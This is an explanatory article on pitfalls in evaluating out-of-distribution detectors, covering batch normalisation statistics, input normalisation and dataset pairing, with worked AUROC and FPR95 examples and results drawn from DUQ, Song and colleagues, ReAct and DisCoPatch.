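# Evaluation pitfalls in out-of-distribution detection: batch statistics, input normalisation and the choice of dataset pair

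## How out-of-distribution detection is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input is unlike the data a model learned from. A classifier trained on ten kinds of clothing will give one of its ten labels to any image, even a street scene or a handwritten 7. An OOD detector adds the option of rejecting the input. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driving system, which should alert the driver to an obstacle it can't identify rather than treat it as an ordinary object. They credit a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the problem and first treating it for deep networks.

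In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution the model learned from. The detector gives each input an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and a higher score means that the input is more likely to be OOD. Whoever deploys the detector picks a threshold, rejects every input that scores above it and lets the model classify the rest. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, reverse the score so that a high value means ID. The two conventions are equivalent, but anyone who combines code from two groups has to check which one each group uses.

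The training data alone do not determine which inputs should count as out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem that has two features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a label that depends only on the sign of the first feature. An input with the values 1 and 1000 has a second feature a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Someone would want to know about that value if it were a medical measurement, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if it were the surface temperature of a distant planet.

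Researchers usually take a second dataset, declare everything in it OOD, and measure how well the scores separate it from the first. But two datasets differ in many ways, some of which come from the experimenter's software rather than the images, and any difference that affects the score can help to separate them. Three experimental choices matter a lot because each can make the test easier than the task it represents: which statistics the network's batch normalisation layers use, which constants normalise the OOD images, and which two datasets the experimenter picks.

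### The procedure

The experiment by van Amersfoort and colleagues is the running example because they also warned about all three choices. Their detector, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), trains a network to place each image near a point that represents its class, with a penalty that keeps the network sensitive to changes in the image. The OOD score rises with the image's distance from the nearest class point.

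1. Train the model on the training split of the ID dataset. Here that is FashionMNIST, 60,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes.
2. Take the ID test split, 10,000 further clothing images, and the test split of the OOD dataset, here 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST.
3. Pass all 20,000 images through the trained network and record one OOD score for each. The clothing classes no longer matter. The only label now is 0 for an ID image and 1 for an OOD image.
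4. Compute from the scores and these labels how well the two groups separate. The usual summary is the AUROC.

The OOD dataset must not be used for training or for choosing settings. Van Amersfoort and colleagues remark that, with access to it, one could trivially train an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the two datasets apart. That classifier's success would not show whether it could detect inputs from any other source. They also point out that many real applications have no suitable OOD dataset. For example, nobody has a collection of scans showing a disease that doctors have not yet encountered.

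Larger benchmarks repeat the procedure with one ID dataset and several OOD datasets. According to Li and colleagues, a common arrangement pairs ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Texture, after removing images whose classes occur in both. Some benchmarks also separate near-OOD datasets, which resemble the ID data but contain other classes, from far-OOD datasets, which also look plainly different. Each dataset pair yields its own AUROC, and the order within the pair matters, because training on MNIST and testing with FashionMNIST as the OOD set involves a different model and a different test from the reverse.

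### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. For example, suppose three ID images have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image at 0.4 scores higher than two of the ID images, and the other two OOD images score higher than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

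AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", and calculating this area gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of OOD images rejected (vertical axis) against the share of ID images rejected (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from above every score. In the example, the curve rises to 2/3 as the threshold passes 0.9 and 0.7, moves right by 1/3 at 0.6, rises to 1 at 0.4, then moves right by the remaining 2/3. The area under it is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9.

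The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all or taking logarithms leaves its value for these six images unchanged. A value of 1 means that every OOD image outscores every ID image. A value of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the ID images tend to outscore the OOD images. A classifier can be accurate and still have an AUROC near 0.5. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper on the same family of methods, includes in its comparison a model with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and an AUROC of 0.498 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

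If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, a short formula gives the AUROC. Let Δ be the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score, σ₁ the standard deviation of the ID scores and σ₂ that of the OOD scores. Draw one score from each group independently and subtract the ID score from the OOD score. The difference is again normal, with mean Δ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The OOD input wins when the difference is positive, which happens with probability

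AUROC = Φ(Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. So an experimental choice can raise the AUROC by pushing the two means apart, or by narrowing the spread within each group. With both standard deviations at 1 and Δ at 1, the AUROC is 0.76. Doubling Δ lifts it to 0.92, and halving both standard deviations has exactly the same effect. A push that all the images of one dataset share goes straight into Δ, whether or not it has anything to do with what the images depict.

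Real scores may not be normally distributed. When van Amersfoort and colleagues plotted DUQ's outputs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, most CIFAR-10 images were bunched at the confident end of the scale, while the SVHN images were spread over the whole range. The definition as a ranking probability still holds in such cases, but the formula can be used only to judge the direction of an effect, not to calculate its size.

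AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector has to use one. FPR95, the other common measure, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The "false positives" in the name are these accepted OOD inputs. In the six-image example, accepting at least 95% of the three ID images means accepting all three, so the threshold has to be 0.6. The detector then also accepts one of the three OOD images, the one at 0.4, so FPR95 is 1/3.

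For normal scores the threshold lies 1.645 ID standard deviations above the ID mean, which gives FPR95 = Φ((1.645σ₁ − Δ)/σ₂). With both standard deviations equal to 1, the two measures compare like this:

| Difference of means Δ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% |

Even with a high AUROC of 0.92, the detector here accepts more than a third of OOD inputs at the commonly used threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Neither measure determines the other. If Δ stays at 2 while the ID standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the OOD standard deviation rises to about 1.32, the AUROC remains 0.92 but FPR95 drops from 36% to 19%.

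Neither measure depends on the ratio of OOD to ID inputs, which makes results easier to compare but somewhat less representative of actual use. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of test. They pooled the two test sets, discarded the images with the highest uncertainty, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. The result depends heavily on the sizes of the datasets. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has close to 26,000, so even a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would reach only about 28% before any images are discarded. Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider this test closer to deployment than AUROC, but most comparisons between detectors use AUROC.

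### Input normalisation and batch normalisation

Two steps in the pipeline subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, and they are easy to confuse.

Input normalisation acts on the pixels before the network receives them. For a pixel value x it computes

x′ = (x − m) / s,

where m and s are fixed constants, one pair for each colour channel. Van Amersfoort and colleagues computed theirs on the training set. For FashionMNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their code has m = 0.2861 and s = 0.3530, so a black pixel enters the network as −0.81 and a white one as 2.02. The constants belong to the model in the same way that its weights do: the network learned on pixels in this scale.

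Batch normalisation is a layer inside the network, and a network usually contains many of them. It acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that the previous layer computes. For one channel, with activation a, the layer outputs

b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Training sets the scale γ and the offset β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The source of the mean μ and the variance σ² depends on the layer's mode. In training mode, the layer computes both from the current batch (in a convolutional layer, over all images in the batch and all positions in each image) and updates running averages of them. In evaluation mode, it uses these stored averages, which describe the training data, instead of statistics from the current batch.

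If the stored mean is 0 and the stored standard deviation is 1, and we leave out γ, β and ε, then in evaluation mode the layer outputs 5 for an OOD image whose activation is 5, whatever else is in the batch. In training mode, the output for the same image is 0 in a homogeneous batch with two other OOD images whose activations are 4 and 6, because the batch mean is 5. In a mixed batch with two ID images whose activations are −1 and 0, the output is about 1.40. The image's output in training mode, and hence its score, depends on the other images in the batch, so it's no longer quite accurate to speak of "the score of an image".

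In PyTorch, the software library that van Amersfoort and colleagues used, one call switches every such layer to evaluation mode. A newly built model starts in training mode, so an experimenter who forgets the call uses batch statistics unintentionally. Input normalisation is handled separately, normally as part of the data loading, so an experiment can get one right and the other wrong.

### The warning in the DUQ paper

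In their FashionMNIST experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues put batch normalisation in evaluation mode, using the mean and standard deviation of the activations from the FashionMNIST training set. They reason that a detector can't rely on the statistics of a whole batch of unrelated OOD inputs, because such a batch is unlikely to occur in use. They also normalised the MNIST images with the same constants as the FashionMNIST images. They give no separate argument for this, but a deployed system could use constants suited to an incoming image only if the image's source were already known. Skipping either step, they write, makes the problem "artificially simple".

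The paper uses FashionMNIST against MNIST because earlier work had found the pair notably difficult, whereas MNIST against NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, is much simpler. That ease depends on the pair, not on NotMNIST alone. When FashionMNIST was the in-distribution dataset, the paper's AUROCs for NotMNIST and MNIST were about equal.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues do not report how much easier each shortcut makes the test. They give no AUROC for batch normalisation in training mode, for separate input normalisation constants, or for MNIST against NotMNIST, either in the main text or in the appendices.

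The published code, van Amersfoort's *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)* (2020), doesn't fill the gap because it takes both precautions with no option to turn them off. Its data loaders hold separate constants for each dataset, so MNIST would by default be normalised with its own mean of 0.1307 and standard deviation of 0.3081, but one line in the evaluation script replaces this with the FashionMNIST preprocessing.

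The mode matters because the script doesn't shuffle the images. It puts the ID images first and the OOD images after them, then cuts the sequence into batches of 500. The 10,000 FashionMNIST images fill exactly twenty batches, so every batch contains only clothing or only digits. In evaluation mode the order makes no difference. If the network ran in training mode instead, the statistics behind every score would come from one of these batches, and the authors call a batch of only OOD inputs unlikely in practice.

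The warning about DUQ therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but other researchers have measured the effect of batch statistics on other models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) reports that switching generative models to training mode sharply lowered the likelihoods of OOD batches but left those of ID data nearly unchanged. In *DisCoPatch* (2025), a detector trained on ImageNet-1K had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.384, worse than chance, with stored statistics and 0.957 with the statistics of test batches of 32. This detector depends on batch statistics by design, so its improvement can't be used to estimate how much DUQ would have gained.

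## What batch statistics do to the scores

In the earlier example, training mode turned an OOD activation of 5 into 0 because the other images in the batch had similar values. The same happens to any homogeneous OOD batch. Leaving γ and β aside, its outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like those of a batch of ID images. Evaluation mode preserves the difference between OOD and ID activations, so the next layer can receive values well outside the range it received in training.

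The mode hardly matters for an ID batch, because the batch's mean and variance differ from the stored ones only by sampling error. For 500 independent activations, the typical error of the mean is about 0.045 standard deviations. A convolutional layer also averages over all positions in each image, which usually reduces the error further.

Switching to training mode leaves the ID scores roughly unchanged but moves the OOD scores, in a direction that is harder to predict. Standardising a batch removes each channel's mean and spread but preserves the order of the images within a channel, the shape of the distribution and the correlations between channels. Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify differences within the batch. Whether the AUROC rises or falls depends on which of these properties the OOD score responds to.

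### Likelihoods under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and assigns a likelihood to any new image. The obvious OOD score is the negative log-likelihood, so improbable images score high. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, by Jiaming Song, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, starts from the known problem that models often assign higher likelihoods to images from another dataset than to images from the one they were trained on. This happens, for example, when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on the house-number images in SVHN.

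Song and colleagues blame models that don't fit their data. For example, if half the training data are near −1 and half near 1, and the model can represent only a single normal distribution, the best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Under this model 0 is the most likely value, although there are practically no training data there.

They then extend the idea to a small example with batch normalisation that one can work through by hand. It uses a flow model, an invertible function that turns each data point into numbers that should follow a standard normal distribution. Each point has two coordinates. The function leaves the first one alone and adds a batch-normalised copy of it to the second:

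z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₂ + γ · (x₁ − E) / √V + β

Here E and V are the mean and variance of x₁. They come from the training data in evaluation mode and from the current batch in training mode. The example assumes that this batch is infinitely large. The likelihood of a point is the standard normal density at (z₁, z₂) times a factor for how much the function stretches space, which is 1 in this case.

In the training data x₁ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ is always 0, so E = 0 and V = 1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, z₂ is then equal to x₁. The OOD data also have x₂ = 0, but their x₁ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/12. The expected log-likelihood is

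−log 2π − ½ (average of z₁² + average of z₂²),

where log 2π is about 1.84. This gives:

| Data | Mode | Average of z₁² | Average of z₂² | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | either | 1 | 1 | −2.84 |
| OOD | evaluation | 1/12 | 1/12 | −1.92 |
| OOD | training | 1/12 | 1 | −2.38 |

In training mode, the layer divides x₁ by the OOD batch's own standard deviation. This stretches x₁ by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and lowers the batch's expected log-likelihood from −1.92 to −2.38. That is an improvement, but the ID data stay at −2.84, so they are still less likely than the OOD data.

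The AUROC follows the same pattern. Every ID point has an OOD score of 2.84. In evaluation mode, an OOD point scores 1.84 + x₁², which is at most 2.09, so the AUROC is 0. In training mode, it scores 1.84 + 6.5x₁², which exceeds 2.84 when x₁ is more than 0.39 away from zero. About 22% of OOD points are that far from zero, so the AUROC is 0.22, still far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Each point's training-mode score minus its evaluation-mode score works much better on the same data. This difference is 0 for every ID point and 5.5x₁² for an OOD point, which is positive unless x₁ is exactly 0, so its AUROC is 1.

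In the example, Song and colleagues say that maximum likelihood leads to γ = 1. But with a stretching factor of 1, the likelihood they state is highest at γ = 0, where the layer would contribute nothing. It's safer to treat γ = 1 as an assumption.

The change is far larger on real images. Song and colleagues measured it in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value under the model. A lower number means a higher likelihood. Their main model was RealNVP, a flow model for images.

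| RealNVP trained on | Test images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

In evaluation mode, the model assigns higher likelihood to the OOD images than to the ID images in both pairs. In training mode, the OOD images become so unlikely that encoding them with the model would take more than 8 bits per pixel value, which is the amount needed to store each value directly as one of 256 levels. The number of bits needed for the ID images barely changes. It also changed little for two other kinds of generative model, rising by 0.01 bits for a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST and by 0.12 bits for PixelCNN++ (which predicts an image pixel by pixel) trained on CIFAR-10.

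The size of the jump depends heavily on the source of the OOD images. Song and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on house numbers generated by a second RealNVP trained on SVHN. With ordinary sampling, the score rose from 2.88 bits to 328. With more varied generated images, it rose only from 5.43 to 16.0.

A second toy case suggests one possible reason why batch statistics change the scores of real networks so much more than those in the flow example, where the OOD data stayed more likely than the ID data. Suppose two channels have nearly equal values on ID data, each with a standard deviation of 1, while their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. On OOD data both channels are almost constant and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. Let the OOD score be the size of the difference. In evaluation mode the OOD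 inputs tend to have smaller differences than the ID inputs, and the AUROC is 0.39 if the distributions are normal. In training mode the layer magnifies both OOD channels tenfold. They still vary independently, so the standard deviation of their difference rises to 1.41 and the AUROC to 0.91.

MNIST images vary less from pixel to pixel than clothing images, so this kind of magnification is plausible. But Song and colleagues write that the change is hard to characterise analytically in deep networks, and the toy case shows only that the change could happen this way.

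In training mode, the score is no longer the likelihood of one image. With the other images in the batch held fixed, it is provably a proper probability density for the remaining image, so it can be read as the likelihood of that image given the others. These conditional densities also provably become consistent with a single joint distribution over the whole batch as the batch grows. Training maximised this conditional likelihood on batches of ID images, which helps to explain why ID images keep their likelihood when the network stays in training mode.

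### A detector built on the change

Song and colleagues present all this as a method, not as a fault. They turn the difference between the two modes into a detector, which they call a permutation test. For a test image x it works like this:

1. Put x into a batch in which a share r of the images, including x itself, comes from the same source as x. The rest come from the training data. Run the network in training mode and record the log-likelihood of x, averaged over random choices of companions.
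2. Do this once with a small share and once with a large one. Song and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9. In a batch of 64 that is about 6 and about 58 images from the source of x.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Count how many training images have a difference no larger than this one. That count is the OOD score.

The result approaches evaluation mode as r approaches 0, because the training images then determine the batch statistics, and it approaches training mode with a homogeneous batch as r approaches 1. The difference is therefore a practical version of the score that reached an AUROC of 1 in the flow example.

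An image's score depends heavily on the other images in its batch. Here, each batch contains either only SVHN images or only CIFAR-10 test images. The test doesn't use the labels "ID" and "OOD", but someone has to know which test images belong together, and a deployed system may not have that information.

The next table compares the permutation test with two scores computed for each image separately. One is the negative log-likelihood, and the other is a two-sided version that flags an image if its likelihood is unusually low or high. The last two columns give the permutation test with a large share of 0.15 and of 0.9, each compared with evaluation mode. All numbers are AUROCs. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

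| Model and ID data | OOD data | Negative log-likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Permutation test, 0.15 | Permutation test, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
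| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The rise from 0.07 to 1.00 on SVHN overstates what the batches contribute, because SVHN images have unusually high likelihoods and a detector that flags high likelihoods already reaches 0.86 on single images. KMNIST and ImageNet are better evidence of the batches' effect. On both datasets, the likelihoods of single images overlap almost completely with those of the ID data and both single-image scores are close to chance, so the improvement comes from the batches.

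The AUROC also drops when fewer of the other images in the batch come from the same source as the image being scored, and for PixelCNN++ on SVHN it drops below that of the two-sided score. Song and colleagues interpret the results at small shares, rather generously, as a sign that the method would still work if OOD images were only a small part of the test data.

 Even at a share of 0.15, each OOD image has about nine companions from its own dataset, while the ID test images never share a batch with an OOD image. (The paper's figures for the variational autoencoder at a share of 0.5 repeat those of another method, so the apparent dip there is no evidence either way.)

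Someone who scores images by plain likelihood and accidentally leaves the network in training mode would get much of this benefit. The average MNIST image would go from 1.2 bits per dimension below the average clothing image to 6.5 above it. Song and colleagues give no AUROC for that case, and it can't be calculated from averages alone, but it would very probably rise from 0.10 to nearly 1.

### Overconfident classifiers

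Classifiers can gain from batch statistics too, for a different reason. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. The final layer combines this layer's activations into one number per class, the logit. The average activation was nearly the same in every unit for ImageNet images, but it varied sharply from unit to unit for iNaturalist photographs of plants, and some units had very high averages. The difference was much smaller in the early layers.

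High activations can push up the logits. Sun and colleagues mainly use the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, so large logits indicate that an image is ID. The abnormal activations, which should help identify OOD images, can therefore make the classifier look confident about them.

Sun and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as one plausible cause. In evaluation mode, each layer standardises the plant photographs with the mean and variance of ImageNet activations, which don't fit them. As an experiment, they standardised the OOD images with statistics from a batch of OOD images. The average activations became nearly constant across units, as they are for ImageNet images, and the AUROC went up. The table also includes their own method, ReAct, which keeps the stored statistics and caps every activation in the penultimate layer at the 90th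 percentile of the ID activations.

| Treatment of the OOD images | iNaturalist | Textures | Average of four OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ImageNet statistics | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| Stored statistics, activations capped (ReAct) | 0.962 | 0.898 | 0.930 |
| Statistics of an OOD batch | 0.996 | 0.914 | 0.971 |

The other two datasets are SUN and Places, and their labels in this comparison are swapped relative to the paper's main results. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, repeats both the figures and the swap, so the average is safer to use than the separate values.

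Sun and colleagues call the last row an oracle and use it only as an upper bound for ReAct. They consider access to a batch of OOD data at test time a strong and impractical assumption. But an experimenter who forgets to switch the model to evaluation mode and scores the two datasets separately creates almost the same condition. The ID images are normalised with statistics close to the stored ones, and the OOD images with their own. The experimenter could then report an average of about 0.97 for the plain energy score and believe that it beats ReAct.

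Mismatched batch statistics can't fully explain the abnormal activations. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights, and with group normalisation, which uses statistics from within a single image. Without capping, these networks had average AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.854, against 0.862 with batch normalisation. On these figures, a network with batch normalisation in evaluation mode detects OOD inputs about as well as the other two. The oracle's gain comes from the extra information in the OOD batch, which the other two networks have no comparable way to use.

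### When standardising erases the signal

It would be easy to conclude that training mode always raises the AUROC. A detector with a single channel shows that it doesn't.

Let the activation follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs, and with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for OOD inputs. The stored statistics are 0 and 1, and the OOD score is the layer's output. In evaluation mode the output equals the activation, the means differ by Δ = 2, and the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. In training mode with homogeneous batches, the layer subtracts about 0 from the ID activations and about 2 from the OOD activations. Both groups then have the same distribution, and the AUROC is 0.5. Sampling error doesn't change this result, because a standardised batch has the same distribution whatever its original mean was.

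The fall is gradual if the OOD batches also contain some ID images. Suppose a share r of each such batch is OOD, while the ID inputs under test are in batches of their own. For large batches, the mean of a contaminated batch is rΔ and its variance is 1 + r(1 − r)Δ². Standardising with these values and applying the formula for normal scores gives

AUROC = Φ((1 − r)Δ / √(2 + r(1 − r)Δ²)).

| Share of OOD images in the batch, r | AUROC for Δ = 2 |
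|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The AUROC falls here as the share rises, whereas it rises with Song and colleagues' permutation test. In the single-channel detector, the shift has moved into the batch mean, which the score doesn't use. Subtracting the training-mode output from the evaluation-mode output gives about 0 for every ID input and about 2 for every OOD input, and the AUROC is then close to 1. The permutation test uses this kind of difference, so it can work where a plain score in training mode fails.

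Shuffling the ID and OOD inputs together into large batches also helps. The layer then subtracts the same number from every input and divides by the same number, so their order and the AUROC of 0.92 stay the same. In a deep network, later layers would still respond to the altered activations, so shuffling wouldn't restore the evaluation-mode scores exactly, but the network would normalise both datasets the same way.

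The same reasoning covers detectors that rank the two groups the wrong way round. If OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only in the mean and spread of one channel, standardising moves the AUROC to 0.5 from either side, so a detector at 0.10 improves and one at 0.92 gets worse. The AUROC can move past 0.5 only if something else separates the groups after standardisation, like the disagreement between channels in the earlier toy case.

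There is good evidence for the first half of this mechanism in real classifiers. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) used the statistics of test batches to help a classifier cope with blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. They compared a ResNet-20's activations on CIFAR-10 images with its activations on corrupted versions of the same images. When the network used stored statistics, the corrupted images produced activations outside the range seen in training, but using the batch's own statistics brought the activations back into that range and gave them a similar distribution.

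Correcting the activations with the test batch's statistics helps a classifier label blurred photographs, but it removes evidence of the blur, at least if the OOD score measures how far the activations lie from those of the training data. A score based on the classifier's confidence might react differently. Nado and colleagues found that the corrected activations tended to fall in regions where the classifier is uncertain, which could help such a score detect the blur.

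The measured AUROCs all point upwards. They rose in the permutation test and in Sun and colleagues' thought experiment, and they rose most steadily in *DisCoPatch*, whose detector was already the example of a large gain with batches of 32. The full series shows how the AUROC depends on batch size when every batch is homogeneous:

| Statistics | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0.384 | 0.345 |
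| Batch of 1 | 0.649 | 0.709 |
| Batch of 16 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Batch of 64 | 0.993 | 0.961 |
| Batch of 256 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

With a batch size of one, the layer computes its statistics from the positions within a single image, so only the increase beyond 0.649, and not the initial rise from 0.384, depends on other images. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the mean and spread of the dataset it comes from. At a batch size of 256, the near-OOD FPR95 is 0.0%, compared with 98.0% with stored statistics.

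This network's training, unlike an ordinary classifier's, encouraged it to depend on batch statistics. The network learned to distinguish real images from reconstructed and generated ones, and the training procedure passed each kind through it separately. The statistics of a batch therefore indicated whether its images were real.

The fall to 0.5 is derived from a simplified detector, and measurements support one step of the derivation. The rises were measured, but in all three papers that report them there were reasons to look for a rise, and two of the three propose batch statistics as a detection method. It is unclear which direction applies to DUQ. Its score is the distance to the nearest class point, and standardising a batch of MNIST digits could move them away from the clothing classes or closer to them. The warning that batch statistics make the test "artificially simple" is therefore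 plausible for DUQ but not established.

### How the fault gets into an experiment

The simplest cause is forgetting to switch the network to evaluation mode. The usual checks don't reveal this mistake. The code runs without crashing, and performance on ID data will probably look normal, because the two kinds of statistics nearly coincide in large, well-mixed ID batches. Song and colleagues' likelihoods for ID images changed by at most 0.12 bits per dimension. Turning off gradient calculation, as people often do when testing a network, doesn't change the mode.

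A network in training mode also keeps updating its stored averages as test images pass through it. With PyTorch's default setting, each batch replaces 10% of the stored mean. After the twenty batches of 500 that make up the MNIST test set, only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the original mean is left. If the experimenter then switches to evaluation mode, the layers standardise clothing images with statistics that describe mostly digits. Reloading the trained network restores the original statistics.

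A PyTorch network can keep using batch statistics even after the code switches it to evaluation mode. This happens when its batch normalisation layers are built with `track_running_stats=False`. These layers store no running averages, so they use the statistics of the current batch in both modes. *DisCoPatch* recommends this setting for its own detector, where it serves a purpose. Anyone who reuses such a network for another OOD test gets the same behaviour, and may overlook it because the script calls evaluation mode.

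Neither mistake separates the datasets unless each batch contains images from only one of them, which happens almost by default in OOD experiments. Test code commonly leaves the images unshuffled, as the DUQ script does, and many scripts score the two datasets in separate runs. With separate runs, every batch still comes from a single dataset even if each dataset is shuffled, so the images have to be pooled before shuffling.

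If the ID dataset is sorted by class and not shuffled, a batch may contain only images of trousers. In training mode, the batch-norm layers then subtract what the trousers have in common, including features the classifier needs to recognise them. This would also shift the ID scores, and the AUROC could fall for a reason unrelated to the OOD images. In this case, the classifier's accuracy on ID data would probably drop too, which would reveal the mistake.

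## Judging one input and judging a group

A deployed detector has to score each input without information about where the other inputs in the batch came from. Test-batch statistics make the score depend on those other inputs, and the usual test batches OOD inputs only with other OOD inputs. The resulting AUROC therefore measures how well the detector identifies a group of OOD inputs, which is easier than identifying a single one.

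Of these claims, the one about deployment needs the closest look, because some systems do receive OOD inputs in long runs.

In training mode, an image's score still reflects how the image differs from the others in its batch, so it doesn't measure the group alone. Some scores lose the information about the group altogether, like the single-channel detector whose AUROC fell to 0.5. A homogeneous test batch makes the task easier only if the score responds to something the images in the batch have in common.

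Where the score responds in this way, the number of test images makes the result look more precise than it is. The DUQ script, for example, makes twenty batches of clothing and twenty of digits. If batch statistics dominated the scores, the AUROC would be based on about forty group judgements rather than 20,000 separate ones.

### How much a group adds

Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID and OOD inputs, and the two means differ by 0.5. Judged one at a time, the inputs are hard to tell apart. Now average the feature over n independent inputs from the same source. The means still differ by 0.5, but the standard deviation of the average is only 1/√n, so the formula for normal scores gives

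AUROC = Φ(0.5√n / √2).

| Inputs in the group, n | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 64 | 0.998 | 1% |

For n above 1, both measures count groups instead of single inputs. The feature is equally weak in every row and barely separates single images, so reporting the last row as a single-image result would wrongly suggest almost perfect detection.

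This advantage depends on the group being all ID or all OOD. If only k of the n inputs are OOD, the average shifts by 0.5k/n, and the AUROC for telling such a group from an all-ID group is Φ(0.5k/√(2n)). In groups of 64, that gives 0.92 for 32 OOD inputs, 0.64 for 8 and 0.52 for one. A single value gives 0.64, so the group average does better only when k is greater than √n. If a batch of 64 contains just one OOD input, that input is therefore easier to detect from its own value than from the batch average.

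### One extreme input in an ordinary batch

Batch normalisation in training mode also affects the ID inputs in a mixed batch. Suppose a channel receives 63 ordinary values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and one value of 40. The batch mean is 40/64, or 0.625. The batch variance is (63 + 40²)/64 − 0.625², or about 25.6, so the standard deviation is about 5.1.

| Inputs | Output in evaluation mode | Output in training mode |
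|---|---|---|
| 63 ordinary inputs | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean −0.12, standard deviation 0.20 |
| One extreme input | 40 | 7.8 |

Training mode compresses the 63 ordinary inputs to a fifth of their usual spread. The later layers were trained on activations with the full spread, so the classifier may mislabel some of these images, and their OOD scores may change too.

The extreme value drops from 40 to 7.8. In a batch of n, no single value can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the batch mean, or 7.9 for a batch of 64. An input at 4,000 would therefore look about the same as the one at 40.

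The extreme input is still easy to spot within its own batch. Detection is harder when a batch contains several such inputs and one threshold has to work for every batch. If a share r of the batch has the same extreme value, those inputs are about √((1 − r)/r) standard deviations above the batch mean, and the ordinary inputs are about √(r/(1 − r)) below it. If 20 of the 64 inputs have the value 40, each of those 20 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the batch mean. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of the inputs in an all-ID batch. It would also accept all 20 extreme inputs, although each lies 40 standard deviations from the training mean.

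### When OOD inputs arrive together

Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that a batch of unrelated OOD inputs is unlikely in practice. That is reasonable for a service that receives photographs from strangers, but other systems can receive many OOD inputs together. A camera with a broken sensor sends one bad image after another. When a hospital that wasn't in the training data joins a system, all its scans may look different. A car that drives into fog records thousands of foggy video frames in a row.

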